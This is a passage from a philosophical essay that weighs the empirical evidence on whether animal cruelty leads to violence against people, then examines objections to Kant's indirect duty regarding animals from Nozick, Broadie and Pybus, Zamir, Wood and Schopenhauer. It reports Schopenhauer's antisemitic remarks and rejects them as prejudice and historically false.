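Reese and colleagues also report that 41 per cent of men arrested for domestic violence had been cruel to an animal as adults, compared with 1.5 per cent of the general population. The 41 per cent is the share of arrested men who had been cruel to animals, not the share of cruel men who have been violent to their families. To estimate the second share from the first, we have to assume how common arrests for domestic violence are.

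If police have at some time arrested 2 per cent of a group of 10,000 men for domestic violence, 82 of those 200 men would have been cruel to an animal. If 1.5 per cent of the whole group have been cruel, there are 150 cruel men. A cruel man would therefore have a 55 per cent chance (82 out of 150) of having been arrested for domestic violence, compared with 2 per cent for a man picked at random. Cruelty would be a strong warning sign, but 68 of the 150 cruel men (45 per cent) would have no such arrest, and 118 of the 200 arrested men would not have hurt an animal.

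The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The table gives the share of men who are cruel to animals who have also been arrested for domestic violence.

| Assumed share of men with an arrest | If 1.5% of all men have been cruel | If 10% of all men have been cruel |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27% | 4% |
| 2% | 55% | 8% |
| 5% | Impossible | 21% |

The case with 500 arrested men is impossible because 41 per cent of them would be 205, more than the 150 cruel men in the whole population. Both published figures can be right only if police have arrested fewer than about 3.7 per cent of men for domestic violence.

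There is good reason to question the 1.5 per cent figure. Mota-Rojas and colleagues cite a similar one, 2 per cent of 43,000 American adults, but Reese and colleagues mention a survey in which 55 per cent of college students said they had intentionally harmed or killed at least one animal. These surveys almost certainly measured different things. If the arrested men answered a longer or looser list of questions than the public did, much of the gap between 41 and 1.5 per cent comes from the difference in questions. In the right-hand column, a cruel man is still four times as likely as the average man to have been arrested, but assuming that 2 per cent of all men have been arrested, more than nine in ten cruel men have not.

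### Does the cruelty come first?

The psychiatrist John Macdonald made the idea of graduation famous with a 1963 paper on a hundred patients who had threatened to kill someone. He thought that bed-wetting, fire-setting and cruelty to animals in childhood tended to go together in the most dangerous of them, but he had no comparison group. When he later compared violent and non-violent psychiatric patients, in work published in 1968, he could not confirm that the violent ones were significantly more likely to have abused animals. Mota-Rojas and colleagues still listed this "triad" as a warning sign in 2022.

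The anthropologist Margaret Mead made a similar claim in 1964, that a child who tortures or kills animals may go on to violence as an adult. Jegatheesan, Enders-Slegers and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Link between Animal Cruelty and Family Violence*, credit her with influencing the American Psychiatric Association, which added cruelty to animals to its diagnostic manual in 1987. Such cruelty is now a symptom of conduct disorder, a persistent pattern of aggression and rule-breaking in the young. Mead wanted doctors to treat it as a diagnostic sign so that they could help the child early. That advice would be sound even if the cruelty did no further damage to the child's character.

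Later researchers asked prisoners about their childhoods. The Animal Legal & Historical Center cites one comparison in which 25 per cent of violent prisoners, but none of the men outside prison, reported substantial cruelty to animals. Prisoners differ from other men in so many ways that this is weak evidence about violence in particular. It is better to compare violent with non-violent offenders. The American psychologist Glenn Walters pooled 14 studies that did so in 2013 and found that the violent group was significantly more likely to have a history of cruelty, but he noted that none of the studies had controlled for other differences between the groups. Emily Patterson-Kane and Heather Piper, who had pooled similar studies in 2009, thought the rates of cruelty in the two groups were surprisingly close.

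All of this relies on what offenders remember or choose to admit. Arnold Arluke, Jack Levin, Carter Luke and Frank Ascione instead used criminal records to compare each of 153 people whom the Massachusetts Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (MSPCA) had prosecuted between 1975 and 1996 with a neighbour of the same sex and similar age. MSPCA's *About the Link* reports that 70 per cent of the abusers had committed other crimes, and that the abusers were five times as likely as the neighbours to have been violent towards people.

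The study behind the fivefold figure, which campaigners often repeat, also counts against the graduation hypothesis. Arluke and his colleagues found that recorded cruelty was no more likely to come before the violence than after it. Court records may not show the true order of events, since someone may have hurt animals for years before being prosecuted. Still, if cruelty usually led to violence, it should come first more often than this. Most of the abusers also had no record of violence; the Animal Legal & Historical Center puts the share who did at almost 40 per cent.

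The best evidence that cruelty sometimes comes first is from the Pathways to Desistance project, which followed 1,354 young offenders from Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years, starting when they were about 16. Interviewers asked whether they had ever hurt an animal on purpose, and checked the answers to exclude hunting and butchery. Those who said yes went on to report a wider range of violent offences. The effect was small, with a standardised coefficient of 0.143, so cruelty accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in later violence. Everyone in the sample had already broken the law, so the cruelty may not have come before their first violent act.

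### A general tendency or a violent home?

Cruelty to animals and violence against people may occur together, even in a regular order, because something else causes both. Walters (2024), in *The animal cruelty-delinquency relationship*, compares the graduation hypothesis with two rivals. The better known is the deviance generalization hypothesis, which treats cruelty to animals as one expression of a broad tendency to break rules and harm others. On this view, a boy who burns a cat is also more likely to steal because of that tendency, not because he burned the cat.

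Non-violent crimes can help us choose between these hypotheses. If hurting animals teaches people to hurt people, it should predict assault better than theft. In the Massachusetts records, the abusers were four times as likely to have committed property crimes and three times as likely to have committed drunken or disorderly offences, not far below the fivefold figure for violence. Among the Pathways offenders, having hurt animals predicted later stealing and drug selling almost as strongly as later violence (coefficients of 0.135 and 0.143). In a separate analysis of five studies, Walters found that cruelty was as closely associated with non-violent crime as with violent crime, at least in male or mixed samples.

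The Animal Legal Defense Fund campaigns on the Link, but its *Animal Cruelty's Link to Other Forms of Violence* (2024) accepts that people do not always start with animals and move on to humans, and that most research treats cruelty as one of several antisocial behaviours. *An Evaluative Review of Theories Related to Animal Cruelty* (2014) favours both hypotheses and regards cruelty as an early marker of a more severe course of antisocial behaviour. The two hypotheses are compatible, since a general antisocial tendency might explain most cases while practice on animals made a few people worse.

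The other obvious common cause is a violent home. Anna Baldry questioned 532 Italian children aged 9 to 12. The 44 per cent who had witnessed domestic violence were three to eight times as likely as the rest to have mistreated an animal. In the Australian interviews, 29 per cent of the women with violent partners said their children had abused animals, compared with 1 per cent of the other women.

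Recent research has concentrated on children who see cruelty rather than those who commit it. In *Integrating animal cruelty exposure into person-centered models of childhood adversity*, McDonald, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) asked 1,072 American adults about their childhoods, and 28 per cent had seen or heard someone in the household hurt a pet on purpose. A statistical method sorted people with similar answers into three groups: those who had suffered little, those who had experienced violence between people, and those who had experienced violence to both people and animals. No group had experienced violence only to animals. *Childhood exposure to interpersonal and animal-directed violence* (2026) also describes a frequent overlap between seeing animals hurt and suffering abuse. The 2025 survey relied on memory, and its groups are broad because it counted even a single incident as exposure.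 Its results still fit the idea that children learn both kinds of violence from the same adults.

Violence at home might lead children to hurt animals and later people, without the cruelty to animals causing the later violence. But a violent home cannot explain the whole link. In the Pathways data, cruelty to animals still predicted later offending after the researchers controlled for ten features of the family, including parental fights, drug problems and hostility.

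Neighbourhood poverty may matter as well. Reese and colleagues studied 302 police reports of animal cruelty in Detroit between 2007 and 2015 and found that economic conditions, such as unemployment and high rents relative to income, accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in reports between the city's postal districts. A model with several predictors and only 29 districts can easily produce a figure that high. The reports also show where people complained to the police, which is not necessarily where most cruelty took place.

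In the Pathways data, cruelty to animals stopped predicting later violence once the researchers controlled for five measures that included callousness, lack of consideration for others and a readiness to excuse one's own wrongdoing. Supporters of the deviance hypothesis can say that callousness leads a boy to hurt both animals and people, so the cruelty to animals adds nothing. Kant, however, thinks that cruelty to animals leads people to harm others by making them callous. If he is right, controlling for callousness should also make the effect of cruelty disappear, because it removes the path through which cruelty works. The researchers measured cruelty and callousness in the same interview, so their result cannot show which produced the other.

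### Slaughterhouses and county crime

Researchers cannot ethically make children torment animals to see whether they become violent. Slaughterhouses offer the nearest thing to a natural experiment, because their workers kill animals for a living and would otherwise have done other factory work. Studying these workers also tests Kant's remark that butchers grow hard. Upton Sinclair suggested something similar in his novel *The Jungle*, where men who crack the heads of cattle all day go on to do the same to their friends and families.

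Fitzgerald, Kalof and Dietz (2009), in *Slaughterhouses and Increased Crime Rates*, tested Sinclair's idea on 581 rural American counties from 1994 to 2002. They compared each county with itself in different years, which removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as its location. They also controlled for changes in unemployment, poverty, migration and the number of young men. They then compared slaughterhouses with five other industries, including steel forging, truck trailer manufacturing and industrial laundering, which have some of the same features, such as low pay, dangerous or repetitive work and many immigrant workers. If hard, badly paid work were the cause, those industries should have raised crime too.

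The result that supports Sinclair comes from a scale combining nine arrest rates. Crime on this scale rose with the number of slaughterhouse workers, and none of the comparison industries had a significant effect. An average slaughterhouse of 175 workers added about 2 points to a score of about 69, or roughly 3 per cent.

The results for particular crimes give less support to the link. Between 1994 and 1997, counties with more slaughterhouse workers had more arrests in total and more arrests for violent crime. Over the whole period from 1994 to 2002, they had fewer of both. Of the eleven measures that Fitzgerald and colleagues tested for those years, seven fell significantly as slaughterhouse employment rose. Only two, arrests for rape and for other sex offences, rose significantly. But reports of rape fell, so the police may have been arresting more suspects for fewer reported crimes.

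Fitzgerald and colleagues think the reversal is due to a change in the official statistics, which began to count small custom slaughterers in 1998. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. The change added 514 businesses with one to four employees each, so about 2,000 workers at most, in an industry of more than 142,000. The study measured the number of workers, not businesses, so such a small addition should not have turned a rise in crime into a fall.

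They also seem to have misread the size of their estimate for the early years. They put the effect of 4,000 slaughterhouse workers at about 2 per cent more arrests. But by their figures, arrests rise by about 0.045 per cent with *each* worker, which compounds to a sixfold increase over 4,000 workers. That is not credible, so the formula probably does not hold for large plants.

Jacques (2015), in *The Slaughterhouse, Social Disorganization, And Violent Crime In Rural Communities*, compared rural counties with and without a slaughterhouse. Those with one had more arrests in total, more for rape and more for offences against the family. The result for rape agrees with Fitzgerald and colleagues, but in their data offences against the family fell over the whole period. Comparing different counties is a weaker method than following the same counties over time, because companies do not choose sites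 at random and the counties may have differed before the slaughterhouse opened.

Even a consistent result would not show whether killing animals hardens people, because county figures do not identify who committed the crimes. Fitzgerald and colleagues say their study permits no conclusions about individual slaughterhouse workers. The arrested men might be newcomers who never worked on the killing floor, or workers the plant had laid off. To test whether the work has this effect, someone would have to measure new slaughterhouse workers' sympathy when they start the job and again a year or two later, and compare the change with that in people who start work in a laundry.

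### Can children learn kindness from animals?

Kant wanted teachers to show children Hogarth's engravings, so he evidently hoped that lessons against cruelty to animals would make people better. Mota-Rojas and colleagues recommend humane education, which teaches considerate treatment of animals, as one way to prevent domestic violence. But the studies they review mostly concern children and adults who have already been cruel or have grown up with violence. Even if cruelty did make people worse, it would not follow that lessons in kindness make ordinary children better.

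A school trial can test this claim directly, since few people would object to teaching children to look after animals. Ascione, who also took part in the Massachusetts study, evaluated a year of humane education in American elementary schools in the early 1990s by comparing classes that had the lessons with classes that did not. He found signs that the lessons also raised empathy with people among some of the older pupils. This is encouraging for Kant, but the children answered questionnaires, and after a year of lessons on kindness they would know which answers sounded kind. In a stronger test, observers who did not know which classes had taken the lessons would record how the children treated one another in the playground, and do so again some years later.

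Such a trial would also need a third group that is taught kindness to people. If children in that group improved more, a teacher who wanted kinder pupils would have no reason to start with animals. Kant could accept this result, because he never claims that kindness to animals is the best way to develop sympathy.

### What Kant can use

Arrest records are a better test of the prediction in Kant's lecture than of his 1797 argument, which requires only that people have a single capacity for sympathy and that cruelty dulls it.

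There is fairly good evidence that feelings for animals and feelings for people depend on a single capacity. Mota-Rojas and colleagues describe a study of 290 American children aged 7 to 12 whose mothers had suffered violence from a partner. About 16 per cent of the children had hurt an animal at least once, and callousness and low empathy predicted which children had done so. They also cite a meta-analysis in which callous children were more likely to bully others, and children with more empathy were less likely to. If feelings for animals and feelings for people were entirely separate, the same traits should not predict both animal cruelty and bullying. The deviance hypothesis, usually a criticism of the Link, also supports Kant here, because it implies that people who are cruel to animals often have something in common with people who are cruel to other people.

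However, more than half of the men arrested for domestic violence had not hurt an animal as adults. Even if one capacity governs how a man treats both people and animals, it could respond differently to a wife and a dog. He may, for example, be tender with animals because they never contradict him.

The evidence that cruelty *dulls* empathy is much weaker. Children may hurt animals because they already have little empathy, and the findings on violent homes raise the possibility that a child's empathy was damaged before he hurt any animal. The Pathways data fit Kant's account and the reverse one, that low empathy leads to cruelty, equally well. The slaughterhouse studies contradict each other.

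Kant told his students that cruelty to animals makes men hard, and then that we can judge a man's heart by how he treats animals. The research supports the second claim better than the first, although the base-rate example shows how easily such a judgment could be unfair to a particular man. But the duty Kant wants to establish depends on the first claim. If beating a dog only reveals a hard heart, a man who stops is no kinder than before. Kant's argument that he owes it to himself to stop works only if the beating makes his heart harder. That remains plausible, particularly for someone who is cruel often and over many years, but none of these studies has established it.

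## Is Kant's argument consistent?

Some philosophers think the parts of Kant's argument do not fit together, so they would reject it even if research showed that cruelty to animals hardens people. Kant says that we owe animals nothing and that we damage something important in ourselves when we are cruel to them. Müller's intelligibility objection concerns the first claim. Müller asks how people could seem to have duties that make no sense. The objections of Nozick, Broadie and Pybus, Zamir, and Wood concern the second claim.

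### Why should a harmless act corrupt anyone?

In *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick asks readers to imagine that snapping their fingers to some music would cause 10,000 contented cows to die. Most people would think they ought to stop snapping. Some say this is because such acts brutalise us and make us more likely to kill people, an effect Nozick calls "moral spillover". He doesn't see why this should happen. If it is all right to do anything to an animal, then someone who keeps the difference between animals and persons in mind should be able to kill animals without becoming a danger to people. Nozick enjoys hitting a baseball squarely, and this doesn't make him more likely to hit somebody's head, because he understands that people are not baseballs.

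Philosophers often read Nozick's passage as an objection to Kant, though Nozick does not mention him. Müller answers that Kant never thought cruelty was all right in itself, since it breaches a duty to oneself even if the cruel man never harms a person.

This is true of the published argument, but Nozick's question still arises. The breach depends on dulled sympathy, so he can still ask why hurting a being I owe nothing should dull the sympathy I need for beings I owe a great deal.

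Müller gives a better answer with a comparison to violent films. If watching them made people violent, a viewer would have a good reason to stop, even though he wrongs nobody on the screen, since the actors get up unhurt after every take. Nobody would find that contradictory. The viewer also keeps the relevant distinction clearly in mind, since he knows that the blood is paint, so if the films dulled his reaction to bloodshed, they would do so despite what he knows. The example doesn't depend on whether films really have this effect, because it only has to show that an act can corrupt the person who does it without harming its object.

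Hitting a baseball is a poor comparison to hitting a dog because a ball doesn't suffer, so the batter has no feeling to overcome. A man who hits a dog sees it cringe and has to ignore that. He may know that the dog is not a person, but sympathy responds to pain, and he doesn't doubt that the dog is in pain.

James Skidmore, whose paper Fieldhouse discusses in *Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics*, makes Nozick's point harder to answer. He argues that people can train their sympathy to follow their moral beliefs. Some people feel strongly for human embryos while others see only tissue, and these feelings tend to match their beliefs about abortion. If Kant is right that persons matter in a way animals don't, we should be able to train our sympathy to match that belief too. Skidmore thinks we ought to, since sympathy for animals can distract us from our duties to people.

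The embryo example does not quite fit. People who feel nothing for an early embryo usually believe that it feels nothing either, so they don't think they are ignoring anyone's pain. Kant believes that a dog does feel pain, so training himself not to mind it would do the damage he warns against. Still, people can learn to be selective, as some soldiers have come to feel nothing for the enemy while remaining devoted to their own children. Kant can therefore claim only that such selective training is risky, not that it is impossible.

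Skidmore doesn't think a risk is enough. He argues that if cruelty hardens only some people, only those people have a duty to avoid it, and everyone else may treat animals as they like. For everyone to have the duty, cruelty would have to harden almost everyone almost every time, and he doubts that it does. He mentions Spain, where bullfighting has long been popular and people seem no more brutal to one another than people elsewhere.

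That standard is too high. Most drunk drivers get home safely, but they all have a duty not to drive, because nobody can tell in advance who will crash. The Spanish example also proves little, because most Spaniards do not fight bulls. But a Kantian who relies on the comparison with driving would find it difficult to defend the strict ban in §17, since a small risk only gives a person a reason to be careful.

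Fieldhouse adds the case of a medical researcher who has a duty to carry out painful experiments on animals. She argues that he either loses his sympathy for animals but keeps his sympathy for people, in which case one can be lost without the other, or damages both, in which case Kant ought to forbid the research. She overlooks the researcher who still feels sympathy for the animals and does the experiments anyway, though Kant's remark about hardened doctors suggests that he didn't expect such sympathy to last.

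Nozick concedes that whether spillover occurs is an empirical question. He is puzzled about why it should occur among people who can draw distinctions, and the examples of the films and the cringing dog explain why. His passage doesn't show a contradiction in Kant's argument, though Kant's evidence for spillover is weak.

### Does using any thing corrupt the user?

The objection in Broadie and Pybus would be fatal if it worked, because they argue that Kant's reasoning forbids us to use anything at all. Their argument runs as follows:

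1. Kant thinks that maltreating animals gives us a tendency to treat rational beings merely as means.
2. Animals are things, and things are exactly what we may use as means.
3. So Kant's claim is that using certain things as means leads us to use people as means.
4. Only rationality could make a moral difference between one thing and another, and no thing has it.
5. So using any thing as a means corrupts us, and we have an indirect duty never to do it.

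This would make it wrong to hammer in a nail. It would also contradict Kant's own principle that whoever wills an end must will the means to it. Broadie and Pybus suspect that Kant noticed the problem and compared animals with people to escape it. They accuse him of excluding animals from morality and then covertly bringing them back in.

Tom Regan, who opposed Kant's view, replied in 1976 that step 3 misstates it. Kant never says that we must not use animals as means, and he expressly allows people to make them work. He says that we must not maltreat them, which is a much narrower claim. Regan gives the example of a blind man who uses his guide dog all day but treats it with love and never maltreats it.

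The argument is also mistaken about people. Kant's formula forbids treating people *merely* as means, and Allen Wood points out that we can treat someone as a means and as an end in the same act, provided we respect their rights and dignity. He thinks Kantian ethics even requires this, since in a community where everyone's ends fit together, each person also serves the ends of the others. If ploughing with a horse made a farmer more willing to ask his neighbours for help at harvest, the ploughing would not have harmed him morally.

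Broadie and Pybus responded in 1978. As they summarise Regan's reading, Kant forbids maltreatment because a person who maltreats an animal treats rationality, in himself or in others, as a mere means, or risks doing so. The dispute then depends on what counts as maltreatment, which Fieldhouse complains that Regan never explains. By Regan's own reasoning, it cannot mean any use of an animal. It also cannot mean immoral use, because then Kant would be saying only that wrong acts are wrong. Fieldhouse concludes from the lecture's remarks on experiments and sport that maltreatment, for Kant, is unnecessary cruelty.

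Someone can be cruel to a horse but not to a hammer, because only the horse can suffer. Broadie and Pybus would say that Kant cannot use this difference, since suffering gives a thing no moral standing. But step 4 rests on a confusion between two ways in which a fact can matter. For Kant, only rationality decides whether we can owe a being a duty, but other facts can decide what a duty requires us to do. Broadie and Pybus give the example of a borrowed book, which we have a duty not to damage. We ought to keep it out of the rain, whereas we may take a borrowed umbrella out in a storm. Neither object is rational, and we owe both duties to the lender, but the duties require different things because rain damages paper. In the same way, the horse's capacity to suffer affects what our treatment of it does to us, so Kant can forbid flogging a horse without forbidding us to use a hammer.

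Their other complaint does not depend on the mistake about means. They say Kant relies on psychology that he does not try to justify, and that even if it were true it could not support a duty in his sense, because it concerns human beings and not rational beings as such. Fieldhouse replies that the wrongness of lying also depends on facts about us, for example that we can communicate and can say what we don't believe. She suggests that the ban on cruelty rests on a principle against doing things that tend to harm one's ability to act morally. This principle could apply to every rational being whose moral conduct can deteriorate, and we would need experience only to learn which acts do the harm. Her reply seems right. It implies that a rational being whose good conduct never depended on feelings would have no duty to protect them, which Kant could accept.

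So Regan's correction disposes of the charge that Kant must forbid all use of things.

### Can cruelty damage us unless it wrongs the animal?

The philosopher Tzachi Zamir (2007) also accuses Kant of tacitly giving animals moral importance. He understands Kant to say that cruelty to animals distorts the cruel person's humanity, and he asks why it should if animals have no moral importance. Chopping wood doesn't distort anyone's humanity. As Müller reconstructs the argument, "humanity" in Kant means a set of moral capacities, such as the capacity to recognise a duty and act on it. Only a moral wrong could damage such capacities. If cruelty to animals damages these capacities, it must be a wrong, and the animal is the only one it could wrong.

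Müller answers that Kant says cruelty damages sympathy, but never that it damages our humanity. He compares sympathy to one tool in humanity's toolbox, and someone without it can still do his duty.

The word "never" is accurate for what Kant published. In the lecture, however, the man who shoots his old dog "damages in himself that humanity which it is his duty to show towards mankind" (Infield's translation, quoted by Broadie and Pybus). That sentence could easily lead a reader to Zamir's objection. But Heath's translation makes it clearer that the man becomes less humane, not less rational. So even the lecture describes damage to a disposition, as Müller's reply requires.

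The premise that only a wrong can damage a moral capacity is also false. A falling branch can leave a man unable to control his temper without anyone having wronged him. Kant condemns a drunkard for disabling his reason for the evening, without supposing that he has wronged the substance he drank. This example also shows a gap at the end of Zamir's argument, because when damaging oneself is wrong, the person wronged can be oneself.

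Zamir might still ask where the moral seriousness comes from, if not from the animal. If the films dulled a viewer's horror at violence, this would matter because of the real people he might one day fail to help, even if nothing wrong had been done to the actors. Kant can likewise say that sympathy matters because of the people it helps us to treat well.

The comparison with films shows that an act *could* wrong nobody on the receiving end and still do this kind of damage. It doesn't show that cruelty to animals is such an act, because the dog is hurt and the actor isn't. Someone who thinks the dog is itself wronged therefore has no reason to change their mind. But that person disagrees with Kant's premise about duties, whereas Zamir was trying to show that Kant had contradicted it himself.

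### What if tormenting kittens made us kinder?

In *Kant on Duties Regarding Nonrational Nature*, one of the two papers in Wood and O'Neill (1998), Allen Wood defends Kant's theory and most of his conclusions about animals, but not the way Kant argues for them. Timmermann quotes the passage that has caused Kantians the most difficulty. Wood supposes that, by some quirk of human psychology, torturing animals made us kinder to people, perhaps because it let us vent our aggression on helpless victims. Kant's argument would then seem to give us a duty to torture puppies and kittens.

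A less fanciful version starts with a man described by Christina Hoff, another critic whom *Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics* discusses. He is always kind to his family and to people in general, but secretly burns stray dogs to death. The lecture's reason for him to spare the dogs is that cruelty will make him hard towards people. But if burning them keeps him calm, and he would otherwise be harsh with his children, that reason becomes a reason to burn them.

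Timmermann comments that Kant seems to be right in practice, since people who maltreat animals are more likely to treat other people badly, and the studies of violent men support this. But Wood is asking what makes cruelty wrong, not predicting that human psychology will change. The easiest way to find out is to imagine that the supposed reason no longer holds and see whether cruelty would still be wrong. If somebody invented a brandy that cleared the head, Kant's objection to getting drunk on it would lapse. Nobody would find this disturbing, because brandy can't be harmed. It is disturbing that his objection to burning the stray dogs could lapse in the same way, because they can be.

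Defenders can point out that in 1797 Kant treated our duty with regard to animals as one we owe to ourselves. Broadie and Pybus thought he should have done so consistently. In their view, duties to oneself come first, because anyone who wrongs another person also betrays his own rational nature, but he can fail himself without wronging anyone else. If the reason for sparing dogs no longer concerns how the man treats his children, perhaps it no longer matters that burning dogs improves his behaviour at home.

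Whether this works depends on what the burning does to his sympathy. If it calms him but leaves him less able to feel for anyone, Kant can still condemn him for destroying a useful disposition. Kant does not let people trade away parts of themselves, and he forbids even selling a tooth to be transplanted into another person's mouth (6:423). In that case the duty to oneself escapes Wood's objection, provided that Kant judges damage to one's sympathy as strictly as the sale of a tooth.

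But Wood can change the example so that cruelty strengthens sympathy. A boy who kills a bird with a stone is sometimes so horrified that he is gentle for the rest of his life. If this effect were reliable, and tormenting a kitten once a year kept people's compassion from fading, Kant's sentence about dulled sympathy would no longer apply. His duty to cultivate sympathy would then count in favour of tormenting the kitten.

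Reading the duty as one to oneself moves the problem from the man's conduct to his character but doesn't solve it. If tormenting a kitten helped us cultivate sympathy, Kant would not have to say that everyone must do it. The duty to cultivate sympathy leaves us free to choose the means, and we could visit the sick instead, so Wood's "duty" is too strong in most cases. But tormenting the kitten would be as permissible as visiting a hospital, and it could be required of someone who had no other way to keep his sympathy alive.

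Kant has two further replies. The first is that enjoying an animal's pain is itself a loss of sympathy. This rules out the sadist, but the person in Wood's example may hate causing the pain and do it as a moral exercise. The second is his remark, in discussing compassion, that there can be no duty to increase the evils in the world (6:457). If a kitten's pain is one of those evils, nobody can have a duty to cause it, though causing it might still be permissible. In that passage, however, Kant means the distress of a person who suffers along with a friend he can't help. A defender who counts the kitten's pain among these evils has accepted that it is bad in itself and gives us a reason not to cause it, which Kant denied.

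### Two defences that do not fit together

Baranzke holds that our treatment of animals tests whether we live up to our own dignity. This view could avoid the reversed case, in which cruelty makes us kinder. Cruelty could still be beneath us, just as grovelling to a patron would be beneath us even if it made us rich.

The defender has to explain why cruelty is beneath us when kicking a football or breaking an old plate for the noise is not. The obvious difference is that the kitten suffers, and that a person who disregards its suffering disregards something that matters. Kant himself could answer Zamir's question, but it is a good one to put to a defender who says this, because she seems to have assumed that the animal's pain counts. She could reply that cruelty shows contempt for suffering as such, including the suffering of people. But a man might be indifferent only to the pain of animals,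 and if Kant is right about persons and things, he has made no mistake about whose pain counts. Or she could return to Kant's own explanation, that cruelty dulls sympathy, but then Wood's example applies again.

Kant takes this last course in his published argument, treating the damage as a fact about cause and effect. This answers Zamir's objection but leaves Kant open to Wood's. Kant's position is still consistent, since he could accept that cruelty would be permissible for creatures whom it made more compassionate, and add that we are not such creatures. Broadie and Pybus, like Zamir, find a contradiction only because they misread him, and Nozick's puzzle comes down to a question about evidence. Wood's objection survives because it does not depend on a contradiction. Wood shows that Kant condemns torturing a kitten for a reason that could recommend it if people were different.

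## What was Schopenhauer's objection, and can Kant answer it?

Wood's example of the kitten revives a complaint that Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860) made in 1840, that Kant protects animals for the sake of something other than the animals. Schopenhauer was a German philosopher who revered Kant's theory of knowledge but thought Kant's ethics was theology in disguise. He made the complaint in a prize essay on the foundation of morality, written for the Royal Danish Society of Sciences and published in English as *The Basis of Morality* (Schopenhauer 1903).

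### Animals as a training dummy

In §8 of the essay, Schopenhauer quotes Kant's claim that human beings have duties only to human beings, along with most of his sentence about cruelty and sympathy. He concludes that Kant wants us to pity animals only for practice, and that for Kant they are "the pathological phantom on which to train one's sympathy with men". "Pathological" is Kant's word for whatever belongs to feeling, and the German *Phantom* can also mean the dummy on which midwives and medical students practise.

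Schopenhauer adds that if animals are things, they are fit for vivisection, bullfights and deer-stalking, and people may whip them to death while they pull overloaded quarry carts. This is unfair to Kant, because Schopenhauer stops quoting him just before he limits how animals may be worked and experimented on and calls for gratitude to old horses and dogs.

Schopenhauer objects that Kant made reason the condition for mattering morally at all. He isn't asking Kant to count animals among the ends in themselves, because he thinks the phrase is nonsense. An end is something that somebody wants, so an "end in itself" makes no more sense to him than an "uncle in himself".

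### Compassion as the only moral motive

In §19 he makes a broader charge. A moral theory that has no place for animals must, he thinks, have the wrong foundation. His own foundation is compassion, and he reaches it in these steps:

1. Every action has a motive, and every motive concerns somebody's good or harm.
2. That somebody is either the person acting or another being.
3. An action that aims at the agent's own good is egoistic and has no moral worth.
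4. So an action has moral worth only if another's good or harm moves the agent directly, as his own usually does.
5. This happens only when he suffers with the other, which is compassion.

Kant thinks respect for the moral law can move us whether or not we expect any good to come of it, so he would reject step 1 of Schopenhauer's argument. Schopenhauer answers that people obey commands only from fear or hope, so respect for the law is also egoism. But he asserts this more than he argues for it. A man who keeps a promise to a dead friend, when nobody else knows of it, seems to act from neither fear nor hope.

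Step 3 matters more for animals, because Schopenhauer counts even working at one's own moral perfection as egoism, and Kant's duty regarding animals is part of the duty to perfect oneself morally. Schopenhauer also denies that there are duties to oneself. He argues that they would have to be duties of justice or of love, but nobody can do himself an injustice, since he consents to whatever he does to himself, and nobody needs a command to love himself. On this view, a carter who spares his horse to protect his own character has done nothing moral.

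In compassion, according to Schopenhauer, we feel the sufferer's pain while remaining aware that it is his, and we do not imagine ourselves in his place. The lower degree of compassion keeps us from harming others and is the source of justice, and the higher degree makes us help them. He calls compassion the great mystery of ethics and explains it by his metaphysics, in which all living beings are appearances of a single will and the separation between them is not ultimately real. *Sobre el valor ético de la compasión* (Pessis 2024) connects this with a formula from Indian philosophy that he liked to cite, "you are that".

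Schopenhauer thinks humans and animals are appearances of the same will and differ only in intellect, because humans have a more developed brain. Compassion therefore extends to animals, and he counts this as evidence that it is the right foundation for morality. As further evidence, he describes people who beat a dog or a horse in a temper and later feel the same remorse as if they had wronged a human being. He also cites an English hunter in India who could not forget the look of a monkey he had shot. Another hunter, William Harris, killed a female elephant in Africa and returned the next morning to find her calf beside the body. The calf put its trunk around the hunters, and Harris felt that he had committed a murder.

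The stories show that compassion reaches animals, which Kant never denied. They count against Kant's foundation only if we already believe that whatever we feel compassion for matters in its own right. Even the remorse is ambiguous, because Schopenhauer describes it as dissatisfaction with oneself, which Kant would expect in a man who had failed in a duty to himself. The hunter's story is better evidence for Schopenhauer, because the hunter kept remembering the monkey's face.

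Kant and Schopenhauer disagree less about animals than the tone of Schopenhauer's objection suggests. Like Kant, Schopenhauer thinks that animals cannot form abstract ideas or act on principles, and therefore have no conscious morality. Kant concludes from this that we cannot owe them anything, while Schopenhauer thinks it has no bearing on how much their suffering matters.

### Meat, chloroform and the old dog

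Schopenhauer nevertheless defends eating meat. He believes that the capacity for pain grows with intelligence, so people in northern countries would suffer more from going without meat than an animal suffers from a quick death it does not foresee. He says slaughterers should make that death easier still with chloroform. (He must have added this for the second edition of 1860, since doctors began using chloroform on patients only in 1847.) He thinks the same reasoning entitles us to make animals work, but that it is cruel to demand too much of them.

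Kant permits almost exactly the same things as Schopenhauer, but his permission never depended on need. Schopenhauer weighs the animal's suffering against ours, so his permission to eat meat depends on his claim that people could not survive in the north without it. Millions of northern vegetarians have since shown that they can. By his own reasoning, people there have no excuse for eating meat from an animal that suffered.

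Neither Schopenhauer nor Kant has much to say against a painless death. Schopenhauer holds that only suffering arouses compassion directly, and that happiness is merely relief from pain or want. A contented pig that dies under chloroform therefore loses nothing that compassion could respond to. He also finds ingratitude hateful but, unlike Kant, denies that gratitude is a duty, because the ungrateful man inflicts no injury. Kant condemns a master who has his faithful old dog shot cleanly. Schopenhauer, who writes with feeling about dogs that wait for death on their masters' graves, would surely despise the man too, but it is hard to find a reason for this in his theory.

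### Whom he blamed

Schopenhauer says that excluding animals from morality is a European barbarism whose source is Judaism. This is an antisemitic prejudice, and he held it more firmly with time. In 1841 he wrote that the source "may perhaps" lie in Judaism, and he later removed the "perhaps". The newer translation in Schopenhauer's *Confirmations of the Expounded Basis of Morality* marks these changes between editions. He also repeats the medieval slander that Jews have a distinctive smell, and uses it to insult anyone who denies the kinship of humans and animals.

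The claim is historically false. The Hebrew Bible includes cattle in the Sabbath rest and forbids muzzling an ox while it treads the grain. It also forbids slaughtering an animal and its young on the same day. The medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides explained this last rule by the mother's pain, which he thought no different from a human mother's. Kant's vocabulary and the basic idea of his doctrine go back to Greece and Rome. Even a correct account of where Kant got his view would not show that the view is mistaken.

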